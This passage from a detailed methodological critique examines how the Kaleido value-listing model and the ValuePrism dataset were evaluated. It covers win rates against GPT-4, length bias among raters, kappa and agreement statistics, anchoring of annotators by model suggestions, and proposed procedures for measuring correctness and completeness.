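| 3B, "verbose" | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| 3B, "concise" | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| 3B, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| 3B, no duplicate filter | 8.2 | 50.0% | 60.5% | 52.9% |
| 3B-size model writing the list in one pass | 6.8 | 42.5% | 37.9% | 40.0% |
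| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The three largest versions beat GPT-4 on every question, though their overall leads are modest. With 400 judgements per system, each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and probably more because pairs of judgements share a situation. The differences among those three versions could easily be due to chance.

The two crowdworkers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.39 for coverage, 0.17 for overall preference and 0.05 for accuracy. Excluding ties, they agreed on which list was more accurate 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A single accuracy judgment is therefore very weak evidence about a list. An average over hundreds of judgments can still be informative, because random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50% and the 60M model's was far below that.

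### Did the annotators reward length?

A longer list should usually win on coverage, but length alone shouldn't help on accuracy, because that question was about the fraction of relevant items. Yet the win rate for accuracy rose from 58.9% with the default settings to 69.0% with the "verbose" version. This version is the same 3B model with looser settings, so its extra items are mostly ones that the default settings rejected, and they should lower the fraction of relevant items or at best leave it unchanged. Removing the relevance filter altogether also raised the win rate, to 64.3%, while the "concise" version, the most selective, fell to 32.4%. This pattern is hard to explain unless annotators gave some credit for length when judging accuracy.

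List length alone doesn't explain the raters' choices. The 60M model listed 8.5 items, more than GPT-4, but won only 37.1% of the accuracy comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo listed 8.0 and won 39.8%. The five sizes of Kaleido produced lists of nearly equal length, but the larger models generally did better.

Comparisons between lists of similar length are therefore the most useful, and they suggest that both filters help. The "verbose" version and the one without a relevance filter both listed about 11 items, but "verbose" scored 4.7 points higher on accuracy and 6.1 higher overall. Removing the duplicate filter left the length at 8.2 items but lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and the overall score by 5.5.

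There was no comparison with GPT-4 at equal length, but the 3B results allow a rough estimate. Drawing a straight line between the "concise" version at 5.0 items and the default at 8.2 gives predicted win rates at GPT-4's 7.0 items of about 49% overall, 51% for coverage and 49% for accuracy. So the 3B model's lead over GPT-4 may come entirely from listing one more item. The 11B model did slightly better than the 3B model at the same length and might keep a small lead. Matching GPT-4 is still impressive for a model that runs on a single machine, but it is a weaker result than beating it. The comparison also used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which current models far outperform.

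Research on other kinds of text suggests that the length effect varies widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), model judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of decided pairs. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer but no safer. But in the human preference data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

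*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that could settle whether raters of lists prefer length or completeness. It compares an answer with a padded version of itself, and a complete answer with a shortened one. A rater who only likes length will choose the longer text both times, while one who recognises completeness will reject the padding. Three of the model judges tested tended to prefer padding, though they also picked the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time. The equivalent for Kaleido would be to add three irrelevant items to GPT-4's lists and see whether the accuracy verdicts improve.

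*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends always pairing coverage with the share of views that are valid, because rewarding completeness alone encourages padding. Fu and colleagues later trained small models with a reward for matching reference considerations and a smaller one for avoiding repetition. The combined reward does not penalize irrelevant items that differ from the others.

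### Contrived considerations

A system that starts with 100 candidate considerations may well generate some that support a terrible action. Sorensen and colleagues compare this danger to false balance in news reporting, which gives a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) gave false balance as one reason for disliking AI answers on political topics.

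To test for it, Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten bad actions that they thought no reasonable consideration could support, and ten good ones that none could oppose. The bad ones included "Genocide" and "Neglecting your child", and the good ones included "Making a friend smile". Kaleido produced no supporting item for any bad action and no opposing item for any good one. The team rightly called this limited evidence, because even with no failures in 20 cases, the true failure rate on similar cases could be as high as 14%.

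The wording also made the test easier. Several descriptions rule out excuses in advance, as in "Killing someone without cause" and "Breaking a promise without a good reason". Others rule out objections, as in giving to those in need "if you can afford to". People rarely describe their own plans this way. A fairer test would use actions that are clearly wrong but come with a poor excuse.

The ten randomly chosen sample outputs that Sorensen and colleagues published include some contrived items. For high-fiving someone whose dog has died, the 3B model listed compassion and gratitude as supporting the high-five. For showing a blind child a picture, it listed four values, all in favour, including creativity because the child could "view the world through new eyes". For honking ten times at a driver, it listed a "duty to express displeasure".

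In other samples, the valence contradicts the explanation. The explanation for gambling with one's boss is that it may show loyalty if it is occasional or harmless, but the label is "opposes". The explanation for the honking is that it shows respect for others, and the label is again "opposes". These contradictions can occur because Kaleido generates explanations and valences as separate tasks, without using the output of one as input to the other.

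The comparison with GPT-4 could not have revealed these mistakes, because the crowdworkers saw only names, and "loyalty" looks sensible on a list about one's boss. In a separate check, crowdworkers accepted 92.0% of the 3B model's valence labels. If errors are independent, about half of all eight-item lists would contain at least one wrong label. A builder could probably avoid many of these errors by generating the explanation first and including it when asking the model for the valence.

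## Checking correctness: is each item reasonable, and do people agree with it?

In the comparison between Kaleido and GPT-4, crowdworkers picked the better of two lists, so the results don't show how many items on either list were sound. Sorensen and colleagues measured this in two other studies, in which people judged GPT-4's considerations one at a time. In one, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said whether each item was reasonable to raise. In the other, participants from CloudResearch, a service that recruits survey takers from particular demographic groups, said whether they agreed with each item.

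| | Approval study | Personal agreement study |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three Mechanical Turk workers per situation | About 613 CloudResearch participants |
| Material | About 3,000 situations, a tenth of ValuePrism | 683 items from 100 situations |
| Question | "This output is good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable). Yes or no?" | "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" |
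| "Yes" answers | 97% | 81% |
| Cost | $4,680 | $3,563 |

### The approval study

Each worker saw a situation and everything GPT-4 had listed for it, with the explanations. The instructions defined the three words in the question. An item was relevant if it fitted the definition of a value, right or duty and made sense to consider when thinking about the action. It was sensible if its explanation was coherent, and reasonable if someone could think it, even if the worker did not.

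This standard is deliberately low. Sorensen and colleagues wanted workers to set aside their own moral views, because they expected judgements of relevance to vary much less than opinions. But workers gave a single yes or no for all three tests, so the results don't show whether a "no" meant that the item was off topic, that the explanation was garbled or that nobody could reasonably think it.

The instructions also told workers to go with their instincts when unsure, and not to worry if they found no bad examples, since that "might just be the luck of the draw". This is sensible advice for workers who might otherwise invent faults, but workers who are barely reading could conclude from it that answering "yes" every time will look fine.

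A second question asked workers whether GPT-4 had given each item the right valence, judging from GPT-4's explanation. In the speeding example, GPT-4 explains that well-being matters because the wife may need urgent care, so "supports" is the right answer even for a worker who suspects a sprained wrist. The question therefore tests whether the valence matches the explanation, which is easier to satisfy than whether it fits the situation.

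Individual workers judged the items "good" 97% of the time and the valence labels correct 95% of the time. All three workers approved 91% of the items and 87% of the valence labels. Sorensen and colleagues report the 91% figure in their abstract, but it is easy to misread because a unanimous approval rate falls as the number of annotators rises. If each judgement had an independent 97% chance of approval, ten annotators would unanimously approve only 74% of the same items.

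For comparison, *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) had 12 people check a model's value labels on 120 moral dilemmas. Their average agreement with the model was 80% for labels from Moral Foundations Theory and 84% for labels from Schwartz's theory of basic values. Annotators have more reason to object to these labels than when judging whether a free-standing item is reasonable, because the labels came from short fixed lists and another label on the list might fit better.

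### Working through kappa

Agreement among the workers looks terrible by the usual measure. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for "good" and 0.12 for valence, barely above chance. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, meaning how often two workers gave the same answer about an item. $P_e$ is how often they would do so if each one said "yes" at the overall rate $p$ without looking at the item. With $p = 0.97$,

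$$P_e = 0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.942.$$

Two workers who each rejected a random 3% of items would agree 94.2% of the time, so the largest possible improvement over chance is 5.8 percentage points. A kappa of 0.04 means that the workers achieved 4% of that improvement, so they actually agreed about 94.4% of the time. For valence, chance agreement is 90.5% and actual agreement was about 91.6%.

Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on nearly every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 models on one attribute and agreed on 13. Kappa was 0.00 because one rater had given all 14 models the same score, so the agreement expected by chance was also 13 out of 14.

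Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa is known to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Some statisticians consider this a defect in kappa. Others think kappa should be low in such cases. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues' reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the things being rated are all alike, as they would be if almost every item were good.

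Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative to kappa with a different chance baseline. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes it as more stable when one answer dominates. For yes-or-no answers its baseline is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.058 here, so the judgements with a kappa of 0.04 have an AC1 of 0.94. Workers who rejected items at random 3% of the time would also score 0.94. A high AC1 therefore shows that workers nearly always gave the same answer, but not that they based it on what the items said. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a related warning from Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original estimate.

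The unanimous approval rates have the same problem. If rejections were completely random,

$$0.97^3 = 0.913 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^3 = 0.857,$$

which are very close to the reported 91% and 87%. So the headline figure of 91% is about what three inattentive workers would have produced, as long as each clicked "no" 3% of the time.

The rejections were not quite random. The reported percentages and kappas imply that fewer than ten in every 1,000 items were rejected by at least two of the three workers, compared with about three expected by chance. For valence labels, the figure is fewer than 30 in every 1,000, compared with about seven expected by chance. Workers seem to have agreed somewhat on which valence labels were wrong, but very little on which items were bad.

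### Few bad items, or few noticed

The published results fit two explanations. GPT-4 may have written very few bad items, so that most rejections were mistakes or matters of individual taste, or it may have written a fair number that the workers approved. To show the range of possibilities, suppose that a share $b$ of the items is bad, and that each worker independently rejects a bad item with probability $s$ and a good item with probability $f$. Each row below would produce 97% approval, 91% unanimous approval and a kappa of 0.04.

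| Bad items ($b$) | Chance of rejecting a bad item ($s$) | Chance of rejecting a good item ($f$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 82% | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.9% |

By the study's low standard, GPT-4's correctness could therefore be 99.8%, 90%, or lower. The figure depends on how good the workers were at spotting a bad item, which the study did not measure.

Another test in the same paper gives some indirect evidence that workers on this kind of task do reject bad output when there is plenty of it, and that they then agree more about which output is bad. Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the explanations and valence labels that different models wrote for about 700 considerations. The workers accepted 94.7% of GPT-4's explanations but only 75.9% of those from the smallest version of Kaleido. For valence labels, the figures were 93.1% and 72.3%. Kappa for valence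 was 0.345, nearly three times as high as in the approval study.

That makes it unlikely that the workers in the approval study were clicking "yes" blindly. But a model with 60 million parameters makes crude mistakes, such as explanations that make no sense. GPT-4's mistakes are more often fluent but strained, like the duty to respect others' property when opening a refrigerator, and the test provides little evidence about whether workers would notice those. It provides no evidence about whether they would notice irrelevant considerations, because every model explained the same ones, all originally from GPT-4. The workers' kappa on whether those considerations were relevant was only 0.073, although any two workers agreed 90% of the time.

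### When annotators see the model's answer first

In both ValuePrism studies, people read GPT-4's item and explanation before giving an opinion. Several recent experiments suggest that this alone makes people more likely to accept the item.

The experiment closest in format to the approval study is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and participants said whether it really was. The researchers had written these figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers, about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that could only be spotted by understanding the rules for what counted as an emission.

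Most of a strong model's bad items would probably be of this last kind. Deciding whether a "duty to express displeasure" is really a duty requires applying a definition, which is harder than noticing a garbled explanation. If the ValuePrism workers were as good at spotting bad considerations as these participants were at spotting conceptual errors, the middle row of the table would apply, and about 1.5% of GPT-4's items would be bad. That is reassuring, but the estimate relies on a detection rate from a task with definite right answers, and it assumes that all bad items are equally easy to spot. None of these statistics capture bad items that are so plausible that no worker questions them.

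Beck and colleagues also tested some remedies. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three wrong answers in a row, which might have made people more wary. Asking participants to correct each figure they rejected made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct ones. ValuePrism's workers only had to click "no", so they did not face this pressure, but a builder who requires a written reason for every rejection may get fewer rejections.

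Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People with a favourable view let more errors through, and sceptics were more accurate overall. More than half of the participants had never filled in the attitude survey, and they behaved much like those who favoured AI. Most projects recruit annotators without one, so their annotators may well behave the same way.

An emissions figure is right or wrong, but a question about a moral consideration may have several defensible answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a similarly subjective task. Annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people annotated each excerpt. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

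| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when the annotators' majority choices are the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

(The score is F1, which combines correctness and completeness into one number from 0 to 1. The 0.79 is for suggestions shown as plain text.)

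GPT-4's themes stayed the same, but its score rose by 0.32 because the annotators scoring them had seen its answers first. Agreement among the annotators also rose, so high agreement among people who have all read the same suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion is right. The annotators saved no time but became more confident that they understood the task. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did little to stop them from accepting the suggestions, so hiding GPT-4's authorship would probably not fix the problem for lists of considerations.

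The annotators may still have been right to accept the suggestions. Someone working alone with 20 themes will overlook some that they would endorse if reminded. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts for what they reveal about the speaker, gives examples of a model catching clues that people had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. A list of considerations is meant largely to remind people of things they overlook. An acceptance rate doesn't show whether a suggestion was a useful reminder or unduly influenced the annotator.

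To check correctness, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the model. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much this can matter. They had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. The help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against labels from the public collection that had also supplied the classifier's training data. A separate panel of radiologists then graded the images and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. Most of the apparent benefit had come from those images. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

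Moral considerations are probably ambiguous more often than knee X-rays, and no panel's verdict settles whether self-interest counts as a value. It makes sense to measure undue influence on clear cases, such as reversed valence labels, and to report ambiguous cases separately.

Another precaution is to record a person's judgement before revealing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* did this, as did Baltay and colleagues. This is easy for valence. The annotator sees "honesty" and the situation, chooses "supports", "opposes" or "either", and only then sees GPT-4's label. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a similar method for value dilemmas. Without knowing the intended answer, annotators said which option a person who prioritised each value would be more likely to choose, and the researchers checked whether their answers matched the intended ones. For relevance, the annotator has to see the item,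 but not necessarily the explanation. Asking about the bare name first and again with the explanation would show how far GPT-4's explanation persuades annotators to approve the item.

### Planted items, more raters and finer scales

The most direct way to find out whether annotators notice bad items is to plant some. Suitable ones might include:

- considerations from unrelated situations, like the irrelevant examples in Kaleido's training data
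- fluent but far-fetched considerations on the right topic
- good considerations with the valence reversed

The far-fetched ones matter most and take the most work to write. The rejection rate for each kind gives an estimate of $s$. A set of items that careful reviewers have already accepted gives an estimate of $f$, and the share of bad items among the rest then follows from the overall rejection rate $r$:

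$$b = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

The estimate is very sensitive to the false rejection rate $f$ when $r$ is small. With $r = 3\%$ and $s = 30\%$, the estimated share of bad items is 3.6% if $f = 2\%$, but 0.4% if $f = 2.9\%$. A builder therefore needs many judgements on items known to be good to measure $f$ precisely.

Even so, measuring $s$ and $f$ would be cheap, because the approval study cost only about seven cents for each item a worker judged. At that rate, about 400 judgements on planted bad items would give $s$ to within five percentage points for about $30, and about 4,500 on known good items would give $f$ to within half a point for a little over $300. Writing and vetting the items would cost more than that, but Sorensen and colleagues could have run both checks for less than a tenth of what they paid the workers.

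More raters per item would also help, because random rejections average out while deserved ones accumulate. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how well the average verdicts of one panel of $n$ people would correlate with those of another panel of the same size:

$$R_n = \frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}.$$

With three raters and a kappa of 0.04, $R_3$ is 0.11, so a second panel of three would reject a mostly different set of items. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 relevance judgements for each of the roughly 700 considerations in the comparison of explanations. Their kappa was 0.073, which gives an $R_{18}$ of about 0.59, good enough for studying items as a group. This is consistent with the weak but real correlation between those judgements and Kaleido's relevance scores, which purely random votes would not have produced. Reaching 0.8 with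 a kappa of 0.04 would take 96 raters per item, or about $7 per item, which is possible for a sample but far too expensive for a whole dataset.

A finer scale may be the easiest change. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), two annotators rated 290 value labels for posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, from 1 (unrelated to the post) to 5 (central to the main conflict). The average was above 4, so they approved of most labels, as ValuePrism's workers did. But their agreement was about 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The measures and tasks differ, so 0.70 and 0.04 are not directly comparable. Still, a scale lets annotators distinguish a central consideration from a merely defensible one, while in the approval study both would get a "yes".

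### Personal agreement

The CloudResearch participants answered a more demanding question. The instructions asked whether each claim, as stated, fitted their own subjective values. They gave about 31,000 answers, or roughly 45 per item, and agreed 81% of the time. (They also said whether any perspective was missing, and the study was partly designed to compare demographic groups.)

This 81% is best compared with the 97% for single approvals, since the 91% required three people to say yes. If the CloudResearch answers were grouped in threes, all three people would agree with at least 53% of the items ($0.81^3$), and somewhat more if agreement was concentrated on certain items.

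The items that few people accepted show where approval and agreement come apart:

| Situation | GPT-4's claim, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping your landlord | Duty of gratitude: tenants might owe thanks to those who provide a service, even if such tips are not customary | 8% |
| Killing a potato to save a frog | Respect for nature: deciding which being lives could upset the natural balance | 24% |
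| Somali pirates ransoming a ship to feed their families | Justice: the pirates see gaining money as a just answer to economic inequality | 24% |

A worker in the approval study could honestly have marked all three as good, because somebody might feel grateful enough to tip a landlord, and some pirates surely think their cause is just. Sorensen and colleagues don't report how the workers judged these items, though such far-fetched items would make good test cases.

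Low agreement doesn't always mean that a consideration is irrelevant. Justice clearly bears on piracy, but most people would count it against the pirates. Someone who rejected GPT-4's claim about justice may have accepted that justice matters but disagreed with GPT-4's explanation or the side it took. In the landlord example, people more likely rejected the duty itself. A builder could distinguish these cases by asking separately whether the consideration matters in the situation and whether it counts for or against the action.

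High agreement is also less impressive when a claim is hard to dispute. Everyone accepted a claim about "Firing Mike" that if Mike broke company policy, management has a duty to act, which may include firing him. This leaves open whether Mike did anything wrong. But cautious wording doesn't guarantee agreement. The claim about landlords was only that tenants "might" have a duty, and 92% still rejected it.

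The 16-point gap between approval and agreement is probably mostly due to the difference between the two questions, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but the two studies also used different people, platforms and samples of situations. Asking the same people both questions about the same items would rule out those other explanations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* did something similar with 11 dilemmas, asking annotators both what they would do and whether a thoughtful person could reasonably choose either option.

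The rate to use depends on the list's purpose. A tool that shows users what other people might care about needs a high approval rate, though low personal agreement with some items is expected. A tool that presents the items as the user's own reasons should be judged on personal agreement. At 81% personal agreement, the average participant would reject one or two items on a typical seven-item list.

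## Checking completeness by asking annotators what is missing

In both ValuePrism studies, Sorensen and colleagues asked people what GPT-4 had left out. Mechanical Turk workers proposed a missing value, right or duty 0.35% of the time, while CloudResearch participants reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

| | Mechanical Turk workers | CloudResearch participants |
|---|---|---|
| What they could report | A missing value, right or duty | Any opinion or perspective the claims didn't represent |
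| How they reported it | Optional tick-box under each group of items, then a few words of text | Direct question on a separate screen, with a text box |
| People per situation | 3 | About 45 |
| Reported something missing | 0.35% | 30% |

The workers' main task was to rate items. A typical situation took about 14 yes-or-no answers, two for each item, and a worker could finish without looking at the boxes marked "Missing value(s)?", "Missing right(s)?" and "Missing duty(s)?". The CloudResearch participants saw the whole list again and had to answer a question about their own views.

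That question was also much broader, since it asked for "any opinions or perspectives related to the action". Someone who thinks tipping a landlord is silly has an opinion that GPT-4's duty of gratitude doesn't represent, even if no other consideration bears on the tip. Some participants probably also used the text box to disagree with the claims they were shown.

The 0.35% is also hard to interpret because Sorensen and colleagues don't state what they counted. With about 3,000 situations, three workers per situation and three boxes per worker, it could mean about 10 situations, 32 visits by a worker or 95 ticked boxes. If it means boxes, as many as 3% of situations may have received a suggestion. In their ethics statement, they report that less than 1% of the validated situations were lacking, which makes one of the smaller counts more likely. The paper's introduction gives the same result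 as ">1%", almost certainly with the sign reversed.

The 30% is the share of individual replies, each from one person about one situation, that reported something missing. If replies were independent, at least one of three participants would report something missing for about 66% of situations ($1 - 0.7^3$). So if the 0.35% refers to situations, the gap between the studies is wider than it looks.

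### What the replies contained

Sorensen and colleagues coded each CloudResearch reply by hand as having content or not. They counted blank replies and replies such as "Nothing I can think of" as nothing missing. Many of the remaining replies said only "Yes", without naming the missing perspective. Others didn't fit the three types, such as "do what is correct" and "Take care of orphan is not wrong". The paper doesn't give the number of such replies, so readers can't subtract them from the 30%. Even if they made up half of that 30%, the rate would still be 15%, more than 40 times the Mechanical Turk figure.

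Sorensen and colleagues treat the replies that didn't fit as a weakness of their framework, which seems only partly right. "Take care of orphan is not wrong" is a verdict, which a list of considerations is supposed to leave out. But some things people might add are neither verdicts nor values, rights or duties. In the speeding case, someone might want to add an alternative (calling an ambulance), a missing fact (how ill the wife is) or a weight (her life matters far more than a traffic law). Any of these could change the decision, so a list could contain every relevant value, right and duty and still omit what a sensible friend would mention first. A builder has to decide which kinds of addition count as gaps before counting them.

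### Why silence is weak evidence

Measuring completeness requires a reference set, which for Wu and Bodhwani consists of views that people actually support. Asking annotators what is missing avoids collecting such a set, so the only known considerations are the model's and any the annotators add. If they add none, the list scores 100%, regardless of how hard they looked.

Suppose that a share $g$ of lists has a gap, and that an annotator who reads such a list reports the gap with probability $d$. Annotators then report gaps at a rate of $g \times d$. If the 0.35% refers to visits by a worker, it fits any of these combinations:

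| Chance of reporting a gap ($d$) | Lists with a gap ($g$) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 35% |

Sorensen and colleagues did not measure $d$, but there are good reasons to think it was low.

People find it hard to think of missing items, even when they know the subject well. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked 62 business students to list everything that mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had all made recently. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 and matched these to their own lists. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them themselves. About 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. The students may have ticked some objectives they barely cared about, since ticking is easy, but that wouldn't explain why they ranked so many of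 the missed ones highly.

Paid annotators also overlook many of the things they are asked to find. In *WhoSaidIt*, more than 90% of the labels annotators applied in routine work were correct for eight of the nine attributes, but annotators often found only about half of the cases where an attribute was present. An expert set the reference labels by reviewing texts that had caused disagreement, so the annotators may have done better on easier texts.

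The wording of the request makes a large difference. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 business students listed their objectives for choosing an internship and then had a chance to add more. When the instructions only asked them to review the list and add anything they had missed, 20% added something. When the instructions also said that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, 88% did. The students rated the added objectives as about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9), which suggests that they weren't just padding their lists.

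The Mechanical Turk boxes were closer to the plain request, but workers had less reason to respond because they were judging strangers' actions rather than planning their own careers. Mechanical Turk also pays by the task, so ticking a box meant extra writing for the same money.

The workers had also just read a plausible list, which can make it harder to think of anything else. In another of the 2010 experiments, some students saw four sample objectives, including "school reputation" and "school ranking", before writing their own. They later recognised an average of 10.8 relevant objectives that they had failed to list, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored people on one part of the subject. The effect on the workers may have been smaller, because GPT-4's seven items cover a wider range than the four sample objectives, which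 were mostly about prestige.

*TofuEval* (2024), a study of dialogue summaries, reports that when annotators rated completeness from 1 to 5 without first writing down the key points, the order in which they read the summaries affected what they thought a good summary should include. They kept going back to change earlier ratings.

### The case that people had little to add

The workers may also have been silent because GPT-4's lists were good. The prompt asked for "any and all" relevant values, and many of the situations are simple. For example, GPT-4 gave five considerations for calling your dad on his birthday, and it is hard to think of another that isn't a variation on them. Broad names also leave few obvious gaps, because almost any benefit to anyone can fall under "well-being".

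The CloudResearch result also gives this view some support. Participants were asked directly for their own opinions, yet 70% of replies added nothing. The business students allow another rough check. If 88% of them had something to add but only 20% gave it in response to the plain request, then $d$ was about 23%. If the workers were equally forthcoming, their 0.35% would mean that only about 1.5% of lists had gaps. I would not put much weight on that estimate, since the workers had much less reason to make the effort, but the published data are consistent with it.

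A list can be incomplete even when annotators sincerely say they have nothing to add. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write objectives for organisational and policy decisions, such as how to plan the evacuation of large buildings. Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who co-wrote both studies of business students, called the two evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create". Yet both lists scored only 1.5 out of 7 for completeness, partly because they left out the risks to rescuers. Most people asked to improve them might well have had nothing to add. Moral considerations in everyday situations are probably easier to cover than evacuation policy, but annotators can miss gaps in those lists too.

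Asking people whether an answer represents their view avoids some of this difficulty, because they don't have to search for a gap. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented the views of 1,208 people in the United States. Average coverage was 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. The scores don't carry over to ValuePrism, because the answers weren't written to be exhaustive lists. But they show that coverage can look poor when researchers start from people's own views.

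### The human-rights checklist

Sorensen and colleagues also tested completeness without relying on anyone to think of gaps. They extracted 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each one, they used a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another to find the 20 closest rights in ValuePrism, then checked these by hand. They found a match for all but one of the 41 rights (97.5%).

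This tests the vocabulary of the whole dataset. ValuePrism contains about 49,000 rights under 4,600 distinct names, and a right passes if it appears once, for any situation. The result would be the same if GPT-4 had omitted the right to join a trade union from all but one of its lists about strikes. A typical list has only one or two rights, so the test provides almost no information about whether a particular list includes the relevant rights. It also leaves out values, duties, and everyday claims such as a friend's right to the truth.

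The only right without a match was protection from arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence. But "right to privacy" appears in the paper's sample of GPT-4's output, as an objection to declaring all of one's income to the tax agency. The search probably missed it because the article in the Declaration combines several protections, so a short phrase about privacy doesn't closely match the whole article.

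Other matches were generous. The researchers matched equal access to public service, which usually means government posts, with "Right to access services", and the family's entitlement to protection by society and the state with "The right to protection". A stricter reader would accept fewer of these matches, so the 97.5% depends heavily on the matching rules.

The checklist would be more useful if applied to one situation at a time. Someone who hasn't seen GPT-4's list could go through the 41 rights, tick those that are relevant to the situation, and then check whether GPT-4's list includes them. For the speeding case, they would probably tick medical care and security of person, and GPT-4's list covers both.

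### A procedure that can find gaps

A builder can get a much more informative result by changing the order of the task:

1. **Collect people's own lists first.** Show only the situation and ask for considerations on both sides, without examples. Simon and Siebert also recommend that people brainstorm before seeing a model's list, to avoid anchoring.
2. **Ask again.** Explain that people usually miss many of their own considerations, and request a specific number more. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the original list.
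3. **Show the model's list and match the two.** For each of their own considerations, annotators mark the model's item that covers it, or "none". Fu and colleagues use a suitable standard in their automated scoring: whether the output contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view.
4. **Require an answer about what is still missing.** Annotators either write something or select "I looked and found nothing to add", so that a blank can't pass for a considered "no". Separate boxes for considerations, facts, alternatives and verdicts would make the replies easier to code.
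5. **Check the additions.** Other people judge whether each proposed consideration really bears on the situation, since annotators can pad lists too.

It would also help to remove an important consideration and its near-duplicates from some of the model's lists and count how often annotators notice. In the speeding case, that could mean deleting all three items about the wife's medical need. The share of annotators who report the gap estimates $d$, but probably overestimates it, because real gaps tend to be less obvious.

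Asking annotators what is missing takes longer than asking them to tick a box. The 2008 study of MBA choices took about 15 minutes per person. At that pace, paying three people for each of 100 situations would cost roughly $1,100 to $1,900 at the $15 to $25 an hour that Sorensen and colleagues set as their minimum. That is less than either ValuePrism study cost.

The report should give the number of people per situation, the coding rules and the unit behind every percentage. "5% missing" could mean that 5% of replies named a gap, that 5% of situations had at least one confirmed gap, or that the model missed 5% of the considerations people wrote. Only the third measures what share of the known considerations is missing. The second will usually rise as more people examine each list.

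## Checking lists against considerations that people wrote themselves

When people write down considerations without seeing the model's list, researchers can compare the two. If $L$ is the model's list and $H$ is the set that people wrote, the overlap gives two percentages:

$$\text{human points covered} = \frac{|L \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{model points matched} = \frac{|L \cap H|}{|L|}.$$

The share of people's considerations that a model's list covers estimates how complete the list is. The share of the list's items that match something people wrote gives a rough lower limit for how correct it is. Neither measure is exact, because people write down only part of what bears on a situation. If they wrote down half of the relevant considerations, only half the items in a complete and correct list would match. A match is therefore decent evidence that an item is relevant, but a missing match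 is only weak evidence that it's irrelevant.

Both percentages also depend on what counts as a match. Suppose people who are asked about the lie to a friend write "honesty", "my friend's feelings" and "getting found out", and the model lists honesty, trust between friends, the friend's right to truthful information, respect for the friend's autonomy and a duty not to deceive. A strict reader would match only honesty, so the model would cover one of the three human points, and one of its five items would have a match. A generous reader would also match getting found out with trust, and would count the right to truthful information and the duty not to deceive as honesty. The model would then cover two of the three human points, and four of its five items would have a match.

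### DailyDilemmas and Reddit comments

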